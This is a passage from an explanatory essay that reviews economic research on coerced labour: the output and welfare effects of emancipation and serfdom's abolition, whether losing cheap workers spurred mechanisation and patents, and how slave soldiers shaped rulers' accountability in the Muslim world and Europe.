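The 9.1 percent rise depends on migration to the North, where workers produced more. In the model, 69 percent of freed people go there, Southern farm output falls by 29 percent, and national manufacturing grows by 27 percent. But most freed people stayed in the South for decades after 1865, held back by poverty, family ties, violence and laws that restricted their movement. The 2.9 percent fall may therefore be a better guide to the short-run effect of emancipation on output.

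Allen and colleagues also assume that free people do not mind living among slaveholders, whereas Bleakley and Rhode conclude that they minded a great deal. Allen and colleagues estimate how attractive a county was from how many free workers lived there at the wages on offer. If settlers avoided a Kentucky county because of slavery, it counts as unattractive in the model even after abolition. The model may therefore underestimate how many free workers would have moved to a South without slavery.

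The simulation does not test the incentive claim, because Allen and colleagues hold the productivity of each place and industry fixed and say that they leave out any effect on innovation. Factories grow in their model because more people work in them.

### Output and total economic gain

GDP measures what people produce but not the costs they bear in producing it, most of which slave owners could ignore. Hornbeck and Logan therefore measure total economic gain, the value of output minus all the costs of producing it, including those borne by enslaved people.

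They estimate that an enslaved person's labour produced about $60 a year on average, counting children, and that a free person's produced about $40 on southern farms. They use a range of figures for the cost to the enslaved person. The lowest comes from the years after emancipation, when planters offered freed people about two and a half times normal pay to work in gangs again. Most refused, so the cost of such work must have been more than $100, which is two and a half times $40.

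The high figure uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If a worker wants an extra year and a half's income to accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying, the value is 150 times a year's income. For someone earning $40 a year, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 percent interest.

| Per person, per year | Slavery, low cost | Slavery, high cost | After emancipation |
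|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | $60 | $60 | $40 |
| Full cost of the labour | $100 | $420 | $40 |
| Output minus cost | −$40 | −$360 | $0 |

Emancipation lowers output by $20 a person in both cases, but the total economic gain is $40 a person in one and $360 in the other. The last column is zero because a free worker's pay just compensates him for the work. For four million people, the gain is $160 million to $1.44 billion a year, or about 4 to 35 percent of the country's GDP in 1860. Hornbeck and Logan compare this with an equal rise in national productivity, which would have taken 7 to 60 years at the period's rate of technical progress.

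Southern farm output fell after emancipation, by about a third between 1860 and 1880. The war contributed, but freed people also worked less. Hours fell by 15 to 20 percent for black men and by 40 to 55 percent for black women, many of whom turned to housework and childcare. GDP leaves out that work, so it exaggerates the fall in what people produced.

The size of the gain is uncertain because nobody can observe what slavery cost enslaved people. The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks that workers accepted for money, and a lifetime of slavery is very different. It is much more certain that there was a gain. Emancipation would have reduced total economic gain only if slavery cost an enslaved person less than $60 a year, and freed people turned down more than that to avoid gang labour, which was only one part of slavery.

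Counting this way also changes the value of some inventions. Hornbeck and Logan argue that the cotton gin may have made the country worse off, because it increased the use of slave labour and each extra slave bore costs greater than the value of the extra cotton. On their high estimate, each person the gin kept in slavery cost the country a net $360 a year. A slave society could innovate and produce more but still become poorer once the costs to enslaved people are included.

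## Did technology advance when coerced labour ended or became scarce?

Economists have tested whether unfree labour slowed technical progress by comparing the same places before and after owners lost control of their workers. They have studied Russia after the tsar freed the serfs in 1861, the Mississippi valley after a flood in 1927 drove out Black farm workers, and southern inventors before and after the Civil War.

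Owners of unfree workers usually have several advantages at once. The workers are cheap, the owner can punish them or take what they produce, and they have few rights they can defend in court or at the polls. The Russian reform mainly changed what a landlord could take, the flood mainly changed the price of labour, and the southern states took rights away from people who had recently gained them.

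### Russian farms after 1861

Serfs made up 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia in 1858. Most of the others were state peasants, who farmed government land, or free labourers. The share of serfs ranged from 0.1 percent in Arkhangelsk, in the far north, to 83 percent in Mogilev, in what is now Belarus. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) used these differences to test whether serfdom had held farming back. If it had, farming should have improved more after abolition in 1861 in provinces with many serfs than in provinces with few.

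They used difference-in-differences and allowed each province its own long-run trend because soil and climate varied so widely. But serfdom might have been most common where farming was about to improve anyway. To guard against this, they also used Catherine the Great's nationalisation of church lands about a century earlier. It took serfs away from the monasteries, so provinces where monasteries had owned a lot of land had fewer serfs in 1861, for reasons that probably had little to do with their farming prospects.

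In a 2017 draft of their study, Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimated that abolishing serfdom raised the grain harvest per unit of seed by 16.5 percent in an average province. A family that had harvested 4 bushels for each bushel sown would have harvested about 4.7. Yields had been rising by about 4 percent a decade, so the gain equalled about 39 years of growth at that rate. But the provinces with the most serfs had started behind the others, and they closed only part of the gap.

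The American Economic Association's *This land is my land* (2018) summarises the published results. Abolishing serfdom raised farm output by 16 percent, industrial output by 37 percent and Russia's GDP by 17.7 percent. Army records show that recruits born to former serf families after emancipation were 0.78 centimetres taller than they would have been under serfdom. Their height reflects how well they ate as children.

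These estimates shrank as the research progressed. VoxEU's *Serfdom and Russian economic development*, an earlier summary, put the gain in industrial output at 60 percent. The 2017 draft put it at 48 percent, and the gain in height at 1.35 centimetres. The direction of the results never changed, but their size depends on statistical choices.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya attribute the gain in yields mainly to the end of the ratchet effect. Emancipation fixed what former serfs owed, so landlords could no longer demand more after a good harvest. About three-quarters of the gain came within ten years, which is too soon for better schools to explain it. Yields also rose only in provinces where landlords had been unable to commit to stable dues.

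Former serfs also made better choices about what to plant. In provinces with many serfs, peasants' crops began to match the local climate and markets more closely. This fits the argument that coerced workers hide what they know as well as how hard they can work.

### Why communal land reduced the gain

In the twenty years after Russia emancipated its serfs in 1861, peasant communes took over the land from the landlords and paid for it in instalments. Markevich and Zhuravskaya could separate this land reform from emancipation because it reached provinces at different times. They found that the land reform cancelled almost half of emancipation's effect on yields.

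The harm came from repartition communes, which periodically redistributed land among their households for fairness. Suppose a family digs a ditch that will add 2 bushels a year to a strip's harvest for ten years. If the commune gives the strip to a neighbour after three years, the family gets 6 of the 20 bushels, and the ditch may not be worth digging. The land reform did not reduce yields in hereditary communes, where families kept their strips permanently.

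Communes also made it hard for peasants to leave. They controlled the passports peasants needed to travel, and their members were jointly responsible for taxes, so each departure left those who stayed with more to pay. Industry still grew. Freed peasants could keep what they earned from crafts and trade as well as from farming, and industrial output rose 2.8-fold in provinces where land was especially scarce, according to the 2017 draft.

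A government commission concluded in 1872 that the reform's benefits were "more or less clear", but the economist Pyotr Struve later attributed the improvement to other causes, such as industrialisation. The comparison between provinces answers much of this objection, because industrialisation could explain the pattern only if it had helped farms most in the provinces with the most serfs, and soon after 1861. Harvest per unit of seed is an imperfect measure, though, because it would also rise if peasants stopped sowing their worst fields.

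In Russia, then, yields probably rose because coercion ended, and above all because landlords could no longer take more whenever a serf produced more. Cheap labour explains little of the change, because the commune kept most peasants in their villages. Bigger harvests from the same seed are evidence of more effort and better use of known methods, but they do not show that freed peasants invented anything or even bought new tools.

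### The Mississippi flood of 1927

Black farm workers in the Mississippi valley were legally free in 1927, but white planters had made it hard for them to leave. Anti-enticement laws forbade one planter to hire another's workers, and vagrancy laws made it a crime to have neither a job nor a home. Planters also attracted workers by offering them protection from racial violence, which the courts did not provide. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, describe the wage that resulted with a simple equation:

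wage on the plantation = wage elsewhere − value of the planter's protection − cost of moving

Suppose a worker could earn 100 a year in Chicago, values the planter's protection at 15 a year, and faces moving costs equivalent to 20 a year when spread over the years he expects to be away. The planter can keep him by paying 65 a year.

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up camps that held 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, but local planters in effect controlled the camps. Guards forced Black men to work on the levees, and the National Guard whipped 21 workers who tried to escape from one camp. Planters could apply to the Red Cross to have their workers sent back. Delta and Pine Land, one of the country's largest cotton companies, set up its own camp and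 moved its workers there by special train.

This treatment destroyed many workers' trust in the planters' protection, and the flood had forced them from their homes, which made it easier to move away. If protection is now worth 5 to the worker and moving costs 10, the planter has to pay 85 to keep him. Many left, and Alex Scott, a planter in the Mississippi Delta, called the departures a "serious menace".

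Hornbeck and Naidu compared 163 counties from 1900 to 1970 by how much of each had flooded. The table shows how a completely flooded county changed compared with a dry county in the same state. Where the table gives two figures, one is adjusted for geography and the other is not.

| Change since before the flood | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of population | 12 to 13% lower | 15% lower | 10 to 14% lower, but uncertain |
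| Value of farm equipment | No clear change | 46 to 81% higher | 124 to 202% higher |
| Average farm size | No clear change | 3 to 20% larger | 79 to 106% larger |
| Value of land and buildings per acre of farmland | No clear change | 3 to 10% lower | 7 to 26% lower |

The flooded counties lost cheap workers, but their total population hardly changed because white people moved in as Black people left. Planters replaced the lost workers partly with tractors, which cut the labour needed to grow cotton by about 30 percent compared with mules and horses. In 1940, flooded counties had about 2.6 times as many tractors as they would have had without the flood, but that was only about four more for every hundred farms. Much of the growth in machinery came later, when mechanical cotton pickers became available.

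The flood also destroyed equipment, but the replacement of old machines with modern ones probably does not explain the gap between flooded and dry counties. Most machinery wore out quickly. A tractor bought in 1927 would have lost about 85 percent of its value by 1935, and dry counties would have replaced their own old equipment by then, yet the gap kept widening. Hornbeck and Naidu also compared counties near other large southern rivers with counties farther away and found no similar change after 1927, so it is unlikely that riverside counties would have mechanised sooner without the flood. The figures for 1970 are less reliable than those for 1940, because so much else had changed in the South by then.

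Planters did not benefit from this modernisation. Neither farmland values nor Delta and Pine Land's profits rose after the flood, which helps to explain why planters tried so hard to keep their workers. They already knew about tractors but preferred cheap labour, and they bought machines mainly because they had lost it.

Here planters mechanised mainly because labour became more expensive. The flood gave the workers who stayed no new rights, and cotton and corn yields changed little, so there is no sign that people worked harder or shared more ideas, as they apparently did in Russia. Coercion mattered because it had kept wages low. But the planters were adopting machines that other farmers already used, and Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was too small to affect what inventors worked on.

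### The end of the Bracero programme

If the price of labour matters, losing cheap workers should encourage employers to adopt machinery even where the workers were never slaves or serfs. Historians can test this using the Bracero programme, a series of agreements between the United States and Mexico that allowed Mexican men to work on American farms from 1942 to 1964, usually for six weeks to six months at a time. By the end of the 1950s growers were hiring almost half a million a year. Braceros had signed up for the work and could go home, but their right to stay in the United States depended on their contracts. The US government ended the programme on the last day of 1964, hoping to raise wages for American farm workers.

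San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, counted American patents for harvesting and mowing equipment between 1948 and 1985 and matched each to one of 16 crops by its text. Before the bracero programme ended in 1964, foreign workers did 55 percent of the seasonal work on lettuce but only 2 percent on tobacco. San found that each additional percentage point of foreign labour led to 3.3 percent more patents a year for that crop after 1964. The average crop had previously received about four patents a year, so a crop with a foreign share 16 points higher would have received nearly three more.

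Patents rose within a few years and stayed high for at least fifteen years. The speed of the response suggests that some inventors already had nearly finished designs, but those designs cannot explain why the increase lasted so long. As the theory of induced innovation predicts, patents rose most for harvesting, which needed the most labour, and did not clearly rise for working the soil, which needed much less.

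Years when a crop had no patents made up 27 percent of San's data. To include them, he used a Poisson model, a statistical method for counts that can be zero. When he used logarithms instead, which meant leaving those years out, the estimated effect fell from 3.3 percent to 1.5 percent.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used none. The first group lost about a third of its hired seasonal workers, yet farm wages and the number of American farm workers did not change detectably relative to the second. Growers instead used less labour-intensive methods and switched to crops that needed fewer workers.

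The growers lost from the change, as the Mississippi planters had. San found a lasting fall in farm values in the counties that had depended most on braceros. A loss of cheap labour can therefore encourage invention as well as the purchase of existing machines. The effect may have differed from the flood's because the programme's end affected growers of the same crops across the country at once, which suddenly gave an inventor working on a tomato harvester many more potential customers.

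### Patents in the former slave states

In *The Shadow of Slavery on Industrial Innovation*, Jung and Yoon (2022) looked for a similar effect of slavery on invention by counting patents in 1,063 southern counties. Counties with an above-median share of slaves in the population averaged 1.67 patents over the 1850s, and the others averaged 1.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patents per person were also slightly higher in counties with more slaves, but that result is of borderline statistical significance.

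This evidence against the incentive claim is not strong. With fewer than two patents per county in ten years, even a substantial effect would be hard to detect. Jung and Yoon also compared southern counties only with one another. If slavery discouraged invention across the whole South, for example by leaving the region with few schools and workshops, counties with few slaves would also have been less inventive, and the comparison would not show the full effect.

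A negative link appeared only after Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when federal troops and officials protected the rights of freed people in the South. It ended in 1877. Jung and Yoon followed counties from 1870 to 1900 and used the suitability of each county's climate for cotton, tobacco, rice and sugar as an instrumental variable. Manufacturing patents then fell behind in counties that had had more slaves in 1860. Their estimate is −2.247, which measures the change in the natural logarithm of patents per thousand manufacturing workers as the slave share goes from 0 to 100 percent. For a slave share 10 points higher, the effect is a tenth of that:

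e^(−2.247 × 0.1) = e^(−0.2247) ≈ 0.80

The county would have had about 20 percent fewer manufacturing patents per worker than otherwise. The estimate without the instrument is −0.842, which implies about 8 percent fewer. The instrumental estimate for agricultural patents is close to zero.

The size of the effect depends on how Jung and Yoon handled counties without patents, of which there must have been many. Zero has no logarithm, so they had to drop those counties or replace the zeros. They appear to have kept the counties, because their main sample has 5,526 observations, exactly six for each of 921 counties, but they do not explain what they replaced the zeros with.

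A common solution is to add a small number to every figure before taking logarithms, but the choice of number can change the answer. If a county goes from no patents to 10 per thousand workers, the logarithm rises by 2.4 when the researcher adds 1 to both figures and by 4.6 when she adds 0.1. The estimate of 20 percent is therefore only a rough guide.

The direction of the effect is better supported. For each additional 10 percentage points of a county's population that had been enslaved, manufacturing wages also fell behind by about 7 percent after Reconstruction, and value added per factory worker by about 4 percent. Neither result depends on patents. But the estimates compare only 1870 and 1880 with 1890 and 1900, and something else, such as low cotton prices, may have hurt the cotton counties in the 1890s. Jung and Yoon found no similar decline outside the South in places with a climate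 suited to the four crops, but that check is weak because hardly any cotton grew there.

They blame the vagrancy and anti-enticement laws that southern states enforced after federal troops left. These laws again limited where Black workers could go, and earlier research suggests that counties with more slaves in 1860 applied them more strictly. This kept unskilled labour cheap, so manufacturers had less reason to develop machines that replaced it. Two results fit this explanation: patents fell most in industries that employed few educated workers, and after 1880 literacy did less to help white factory workers in these counties get skilled jobs.

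Farm patents did not fall, and Jung and Yoon argue that this is because farms had relied on coerced labour all along, so the laws only restored old conditions. That is reasonable, but it means their comparison, which detects only changes, cannot show whether slavery had discouraged farm inventions before the war. In manufacturing, the loss of rights probably came first and led to cheap labour. It could also have led to weaker courts, poorer schools and less investment, and Jung and Yoon cannot separate their effects from that of cheap labour. They kept their main conclusion in the published version, Jung and Yoon (2025).

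### Black inventors in the North and South

Black Americans had different rights in the North and the South, so comparing inventors in the two regions is another way to judge whether lost rights mattered. In *Reassessing the Contributions of Black Inventors to the Golden Age of Innovation*, Andrews and Rothwell (2023) matched the names and towns on patents to census records from seven years between 1870 and 1940. Black people in the North patented at about the same rate as white people there, and at a far higher rate than white people in the South. Because most Black Americans lived in the South, where few people of either race patented, location explains up to 75 percent of the gap in patenting between Black and white Americans.

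The matching method could exaggerate how similar the rates for the two races are in the same city. Patents don't record race, and several people in the same town may share the inventor's name. If a patent belongs to a John Smith in New York and the census lists three men of that name there, one of them Black, Andrews and Rothwell credit a third of the patent to a Black inventor. If the real inventor is white, the method gives Black New Yorkers credit for part of a white man's patent.

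The problem is common, because only 27 percent of the patents with at least one possible Black inventor match exactly one person. Andrews and Rothwell report similar patterns when they use only the patents that match one person and when they give Black inventors no credit for uncertain cases. This makes the gap between North and South more believable than the near-equality within the North. Their estimate that Black Americans obtained about 50,000 patents between 1870 and 1940 is less certain, because it extrapolates from 927 patents. Henry Baker, a Black patent examiner who surveyed patent lawyers in the early twentieth century, could confirm only about 1,000 up to his time.

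People who moved north may also have been more ambitious or better trained than those who stayed. Garrett Morgan, who invented an early gas mask, was born in Kentucky but moved to Ohio as a teenager. If many future inventors did the same, part of the gap between the regions comes from who left the South rather than how the South treated those who stayed.

Lost rights are not a complete explanation either, since white southerners kept their rights and still patented much less than Black northerners. Cheap labour could have reduced demand for their inventions. The lack of industry could also have held them back, since a would-be inventor in Mississippi had few factories where he could learn a trade or sell a machine. A Black mechanic who moved from there to Cleveland gained higher wages, safer courts, better schools and more workshops all at once, so we cannot tell from his patents which of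 these made the difference.

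## When do rulers share power, and what changed when they used slave soldiers?

The consent claim assumes that rulers listen to free people because they need something from them. Political scientists have developed this assumption into a bargaining theory of accountability, in which a ruler concedes assemblies and rights to people whose taxes, military service or knowledge he cannot easily take by force. If the theory is right, unfree labour frees a ruler from needing his subjects' consent only when it supplies what they used to supply or gives him the means to take it from them.

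Armies provide the clearest test. From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers used purchased or captured slaves as professional soldiers, a practice known as military slavery. Kings in Western Europe relied more on landowners, who owed them military service but could refuse to turn up.

### Why rulers bargain

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modelled such bargains with the rise of European parliaments in mind. A government that wants revenue can make people more willing to pay taxes by following their wishes on policy. The more easily taxpayers can move what they own, the better the bargain they get. A wool merchant can ship his stock to a foreign port, so a king has to offer him something, such as a say over customs duties. The king has less need to bargain with a farmer, who can't move his fields.

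Rulers therefore make concessions only to particular groups, and Bates and Lien thought this explained both the origins and the limits of democracy. Their reasoning also applies to serfs, who lose this bargaining power when the law binds them to the land.

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that rulers cannot collect taxes by force alone. She called most taxpaying "quasi-voluntary". People pay partly because they believe that the ruler will keep his promises and that their neighbours are paying too, and partly because he punishes those who don't. He can punish only a few people, so he loses revenue if he breaks his word and many stop paying. Levi argued that English kings had to concede more than French kings because their bargaining position was weaker.

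In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage (2020) found similar bargains far beyond Europe. He uses "early democracy" for any system in which a ruler governed with a council or assembly he did not control. In 1636 a French missionary compared the central council of the Huron, a people of what is now Ontario, to France's Estates General. The Huron governed through their council, but French kings had not called the Estates General for over twenty years and would not do so again until 1789.

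Stasavage argues that early democracy was more common in small societies, where people could easily attend a council, and in places where rulers did not know how much people produced. It was also more common where rulers needed their people more than the people needed them. Rulers who could not compel men to fight offered them political rights. Athens, which needed poor citizens to row its warships, is the most famous example of a state that relied on its citizens for military service. Rulers also had to govern more carefully when their subjects could easily move away.

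A ruler may also share power to get information. Suppose a village has harvested either 100 or 200 bushels, and the ruler does not know which. If he demands 60, he gives up revenue in a good year. If he demands 120, he asks for more than exists in a bad year, and the villagers revolt or flee. A council of villagers knows the size of the harvest, and has a reason to tell him if it gets a say in how much he takes.

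*Origins of Early Democracy* (Ahmed and Stasavage, 2020) tested this idea on a standard sample of societies that anthropologists have described in detail. It examined whether rulers were more likely to govern through a council where the quality of farmland varied more within an area. *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Visnjic, 2020) reports that regions with more variable harvests were significantly more likely to have councils. But uneven land may also have kept societies small, which would have favoured councils for a different reason.

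A ruler could avoid bargaining by appointing officials who answered only to him. These officials could assess harvests, collect taxes and conscript soldiers without his giving anyone political rights. Without them, he could use force only against people within easy reach. In 1310 Philip IV of France had 54 Knights Templar burned at the stake in Paris, three years after seizing the assets of their order, which had served as his bankers. But Stasavage notes that Philip lacked the officials to plunder his subjects on a larger scale.

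A research summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of American academics, disputes the idea that parliaments grew where kings were weak. When the English Parliament was forming in the thirteenth century, the crown had already subdued the great lords and drawn them into national finance. The lords therefore had a stake in how much the state collected, and a reason to support an assembly that could monitor it.

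This is a serious objection to Levi's comparison of England and France, but it is compatible with a bargain between king and lords. A lord who can ignore every tax demand gains little by attending a parliament to discuss taxes. For a bargain, the king must be able to take something from him by force, but less than the lord would give willingly.

### What slaves add to the bargain

Suppose a ruler can take 40 from his subjects by force or get 100 by agreement. He values the discretion he would lose by agreeing at 30, because an assembly could then block his wars or make him dismiss his favourites. The agreement is still worth 70 to him, so he chooses it over force. The table shows how slaves could change his choice.

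| Situation | Force | Agreement | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slaves | 40 | 100 − 30 = 70 | Agreement |
| Slaves in his mines earn him 50 | 50 + 40 = 90 | 50 + 100 − 30 = 120 | Agreement |
| He needs only 100 in all, and slaves supply 50 of it | 50 + 40 = 90 | 50 + 50 − 30 = 70 | Force |
| He spends 10 of the mine income on guards, who raise what he can take by force to 85 | 40 + 85 = 125 | 50 + 100 − 30 = 120 | Force |

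The ruler gets the income from the mines either way, so it does not change his choice. He refuses the agreement only if slaves replace what his subjects supply, or if they help him take more than 70 from his subjects after he pays for the extra force. So the consent claim is too simple if it means that any ruler who grows rich from slaves can ignore free people.

The guards in the last row would be worth hiring even without the mines, because 85 less their cost of 10 is 75, which is more than 70. Slaves matter in that case only if the ruler previously could not pay guards in advance or could not find any willing to attack his subjects. Local men might refuse to rob their own relatives, but a slave from a distant country has no relatives among his victims.

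The example also assumes that the ruler's loss from sharing power stays at 30. A rich ruler may care less about extra revenue and more about getting his own way. If the mine income led him to value his discretion at 65, the agreement would be worth only 35 to him and he would choose force. Slaves or oil wells could then make a ruler less accountable without replacing anything his subjects supply.

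### Reigns in Europe and the Muslim world

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long rulers stayed in power in Western Europe and the Muslim world before 1500. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but Western European kings then began to reign longer than Muslim sultans, and the gap was clear by about 1100.

Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how rulers raised armies. A feudal European king gave nobles land in return for soldiers. He needed their cooperation, and they could use their soldiers to restrain him. In 1215 King John's barons rebelled and made him accept Magna Carta, which let a committee of 25 of them seize his castles if he broke its terms. Muslim sultans used mamluks, slaves imported from non-Muslim lands and trained as soldiers. These sultans depended less on local notables, who therefore had less bargaining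 power.

Blaydes and Chaney compared reigns using lists of dynasties and maps of Europe and the Muslim world for each century. They controlled for the size of each state, because a large empire might be harder to hold together. In a separate check, they found no systematic relationship between a state's size and the length of its rulers' reigns after 1000.

They explain the link between landholding and revolt with a small model in the *Online Appendix for “The Feudal Revolution and Europe’s Rise”*. Soldiers control a share of the land that the ruler cannot take away. If they revolt and win, they get everything, and if they lose, they forfeit what they have. They therefore revolt when:

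chance of success > soldiers' share of the land

Soldiers who hold more land have more to lose by revolting, so their ruler is safer. For example, if a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success, soldiers with 10 percent of the land will revolt, while soldiers with 40 percent will stay loyal.

The model also explains why a short-sighted ruler would not give soldiers land. If the country produces 100 a year, a ruler whose soldiers own 40 percent of the land gets 60. A ruler with landless soldiers faces a revolt each year, which he has a 70 percent chance of surviving. He keeps everything if he survives, so he gets 70 on average in the first year. In the second year he gets only 49 on average, because he must survive both revolts. His two-year total is therefore 119, slightly less than the 120 he would get by giving soldiers land.

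Slavery itself plays no part in the model. Free mercenaries without land would revolt for the same reason, and Blaydes and Chaney treat mercenaries and mamluks alike. Any effect of slavery itself must come from something the model leaves out, such as a ruler's ability to buy soldiers who had no family or allies in his country.

Blaydes and Chaney also checked whether longer reigns meant fewer overthrows. The table gives the difference in the share of rulers deposed, based on 1,574 rulers.

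| Century | Western European rulers compared with Muslim rulers |
|---|---|
| Eighth | 14 percentage points more likely to lose power by deposition |
| Ninth | 10 points more likely |
| Tenth | 27 points less likely |
| Eleventh | 14 points less likely |
| Twelfth | 21 points less likely |
| Thirteenth | 18 points less likely |
| Fourteenth | 21 points less likely |
| Fifteenth | 35 points less likely |

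The gap had already opened in the tenth century, when feudal arrangements were still spreading in Europe. Part of the change may therefore have come from the Muslim world, where the Abbasid Caliphate, which had once ruled from North Africa to Central Asia, was breaking up. The figures also count rulers whom foreign conquerors removed, and in the thirteenth century the Mongols destroyed several Muslim dynasties but none in Western Europe. The Mongol conquests cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because the gap was no wider in that century than in the twelfth.

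### Is a long reign a sign of accountability?

Even if slave armies shortened reigns, that would not show that they made rulers less accountable. A king may last because he bargains with his nobles or because nobody can resist him. Louis XIV of France reigned for 72 years without calling the Estates General. Sultans whose soldiers overthrew them were accountable to those soldiers, though not to taxpayers.

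In Venice, by contrast, the rulers, called doges, answered to powerful councils of nobles. Their reigns were usually short because the nobles elected old men, at an average age of 72. Blaydes and Chaney left out Venice and Genoa because their rulers were elected rather than dynastic, although they report that including them does not change the overall results. Venice still shows that reign length is a poor measure of accountability, because the doges' reigns were short as a result of the nobles' control.

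The Abbasid caliphs show the same problem. Stasavage calculates that they reigned for only eight years on average before 945, when they became figureheads. Later caliphs lasted longer because there was little reason to overthrow a ruler without power.

Blaydes and Chaney also tested their theory on Japan, which developed its own form of feudalism in the late twelfth century. They found that the trend in reign lengths changed most sharply in 1142, a few decades before feudalism developed. The change is statistically significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level. If the reigns were those of emperors, the evidence is weaker still, because military rulers called shoguns took over most of the emperors' power from the 1180s.

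### Inheritance and other explanations

European kings may also have reigned longer because of primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain why this might help. If a king names no heir, nobles have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because they do not know who will reward them after his death. A brother named as heir may be too old to wait for the king to die, but a son is usually young enough.

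They collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

| Who inherited | Average reign | Share of monarchs whom domestic rivals overthrew or killed |
|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 21.6 years | 16 percent |
| Winner of an election, usually by nobles | 12.4 years | 49 percent |
| Ruler's brother | 9.1 years | 57 percent |

Adjusted for religion, foreign threats and other factors, the risk of deposition was nearly two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. The effect was about as large in a stricter test that compared each state only with itself at other times. Rulers faced about half the risk of deposition in states with a parliament as in states without one, but within a given state, they were no safer in centuries with a parliament than in centuries without one.

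This weakens the argument that sharing power made kings safer, but the measure of parliaments was crude. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a state as having a parliament if one met even once in a century. An assembly that met every year and controlled taxes therefore counts the same as one that met only once.

Primogeniture probably did not start the divergence between Europe and the Muslim world. Blaydes and Chaney point out that it became widespread only in the twelfth century, long after European reigns had begun to lengthen. But it could have widened the gap later, since Muslim dynasties rarely followed it. Kokkonen and Sundell looked at nine modern absolute monarchies in the Muslim world and found that all six without primogeniture had deposed at least one monarch since 1900, while the three with it had deposed none. The sample is tiny, but neither feudalism nor slave soldiers can explain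 the difference.

Another possible cause is polygyny, or having several wives, which gave a ruler more sons to fight over the throne. But Stasavage notes that China's Song emperors and Persia's Sasanian kings also had several wives and reigned longer than the early Abbasids.

Abbasid history gives some support to Blaydes and Chaney. Al-Mu'tasim became caliph in 833 with a personal army of several thousand Turkish slaves. The seven caliphs before him reigned for an average of about twelve years, while the fifteen from al-Mu'tasim to 946 averaged about seven and a half. In 861 Turkish officers murdered his son al-Mutawakkil, and the next four caliphs together reigned for only nine years.

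Cause and effect are hard to separate even here. The caliphate had recently been through a civil war between two brothers, and al-Mu'tasim bought slaves partly because he distrusted the existing army. Insecure rulers had the most reason to buy slave soldiers, so some of their reigns may have been short because they were already in danger.

### How slave soldiers took power in Egypt

In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought large numbers of Turkish boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea. He had them converted to Islam, trained as cavalry and then freed. They still depended on him, because he controlled their pay and promotion and they had no relatives or property in Egypt. He housed his favourite regiment, the Bahriyya, on an island in the Nile.

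Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a crusading army under Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had been a slave, hid his death so that his army would keep fighting. The Bahriyya helped defeat the French at Mansura in February 1250. Then al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived to take the throne, gave important posts to his own followers and threatened the regiment's officers, who murdered him in May.

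The officers made Shajar al-Durr sultan, but within three months she gave up the throne to Aybak, a mamluk commander whom she married. Former slaves then dominated Egypt until the Ottoman Empire conquered it in 1517. About fifty reigns occurred in those 267 years, lasting just over five years each on average.

Slave soldiers had freed al-Salih from relying on Egyptian landowners, but he and his family now relied on the soldiers, who might take everything. Egyptian taxpayers did not gain from the sultans' insecurity, because the military elite that replaced the dynasty did not need their consent either.

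The name "Mamluk Sultanate" suggests that slave soldiers always ruled, and historians disagree about how well it fits. Writers at the time often called it the state of the Turks. The sultans had been slaves or were descended from slaves, but most mamluks were legally free by the time they held power. Free-born soldiers served in the army, and descendants of the sultan Qalawun held the throne for most of the century after 1279. Blaydes and Chaney's argument is also about the whole Muslim world, where some rulers relied mainly on free tribal warriors. Comparing it with another large region cannot show whether reigns were shorter in the states that used the most mamluks.

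Egypt's soldiers eventually lived off much of its land, but they held it as *iqta*, a right to collect a district's revenue that the sultan could reassign. This makes their holdings easier to reconcile with Blaydes and Chaney's model. In 1315 the sultan al-Nasir Muhammad resurveyed the country and raised his own share of the land from 4/24 to 10/24. Holdings he could reduce gave soldiers less reason to stay loyal than land their families could keep.

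Slave soldiers did not always seize the throne. Ottoman sultans took Christian boys from the Balkans and trained many of them as infantry called janissaries. In 1622 janissaries deposed and killed Osman II, who was apparently planning to replace them with a new army, but they put another member of his family on the throne. The janissaries never governed in their own name, but it was dangerous for any sultan to ignore them.

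### Nobles and serfs in Poland-Lithuania

Unfree labour had the opposite effect on the ruler's power in Poland-Lithuania, a large eastern European state formed by the union of two countries under one monarch. Its nobles owned the estates and controlled the serfs who worked them. They made up 6 to 10 percent of the population, a far larger share than in most of Europe, and constrained their king more than almost any other elite constrained its ruler.

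The nobles won this power through a series of bargains. In 1374 King Louis, who had no son, cut the nobles' land tax in return for their accepting one of his daughters as heir. In 1454 Casimir IV, who needed the nobles for a war against the Teutonic Knights, promised not to raise new taxes or call out their army without the consent of their local assemblies. A law of 1505 stopped the king from making new laws without the approval of parliament, which nobles controlled. From 1573 they elected each king, who had to swear to call parliament every two years and to let them disobey him if he broke his terms.

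Louis and Casimir made concessions in exchange for a peaceful succession and soldiers, as the bargaining theory predicts. Most of the nobles' wealth was land, so its mobility had little to do with these concessions. Serf labour cannot have been the original source of the nobles' power, because they won their first great concessions before they bound the peasants tightly to the land. A law of 1496 allowed only one peasant to leave each village a year, and a law of 1520 required at least one day's labour a week from a standard holding. Lords later demanded much more labour.

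Serfdom did help the nobles keep their power. Their serfs grew grain, which the nobles sold through the port of Gdańsk for an income the king did not control. But the nobles' liberty made the serfs worse off. In the early sixteenth century royal courts stopped hearing serfs' complaints against their lords, so serfs could no longer appeal to the king, who might have restrained the nobles.

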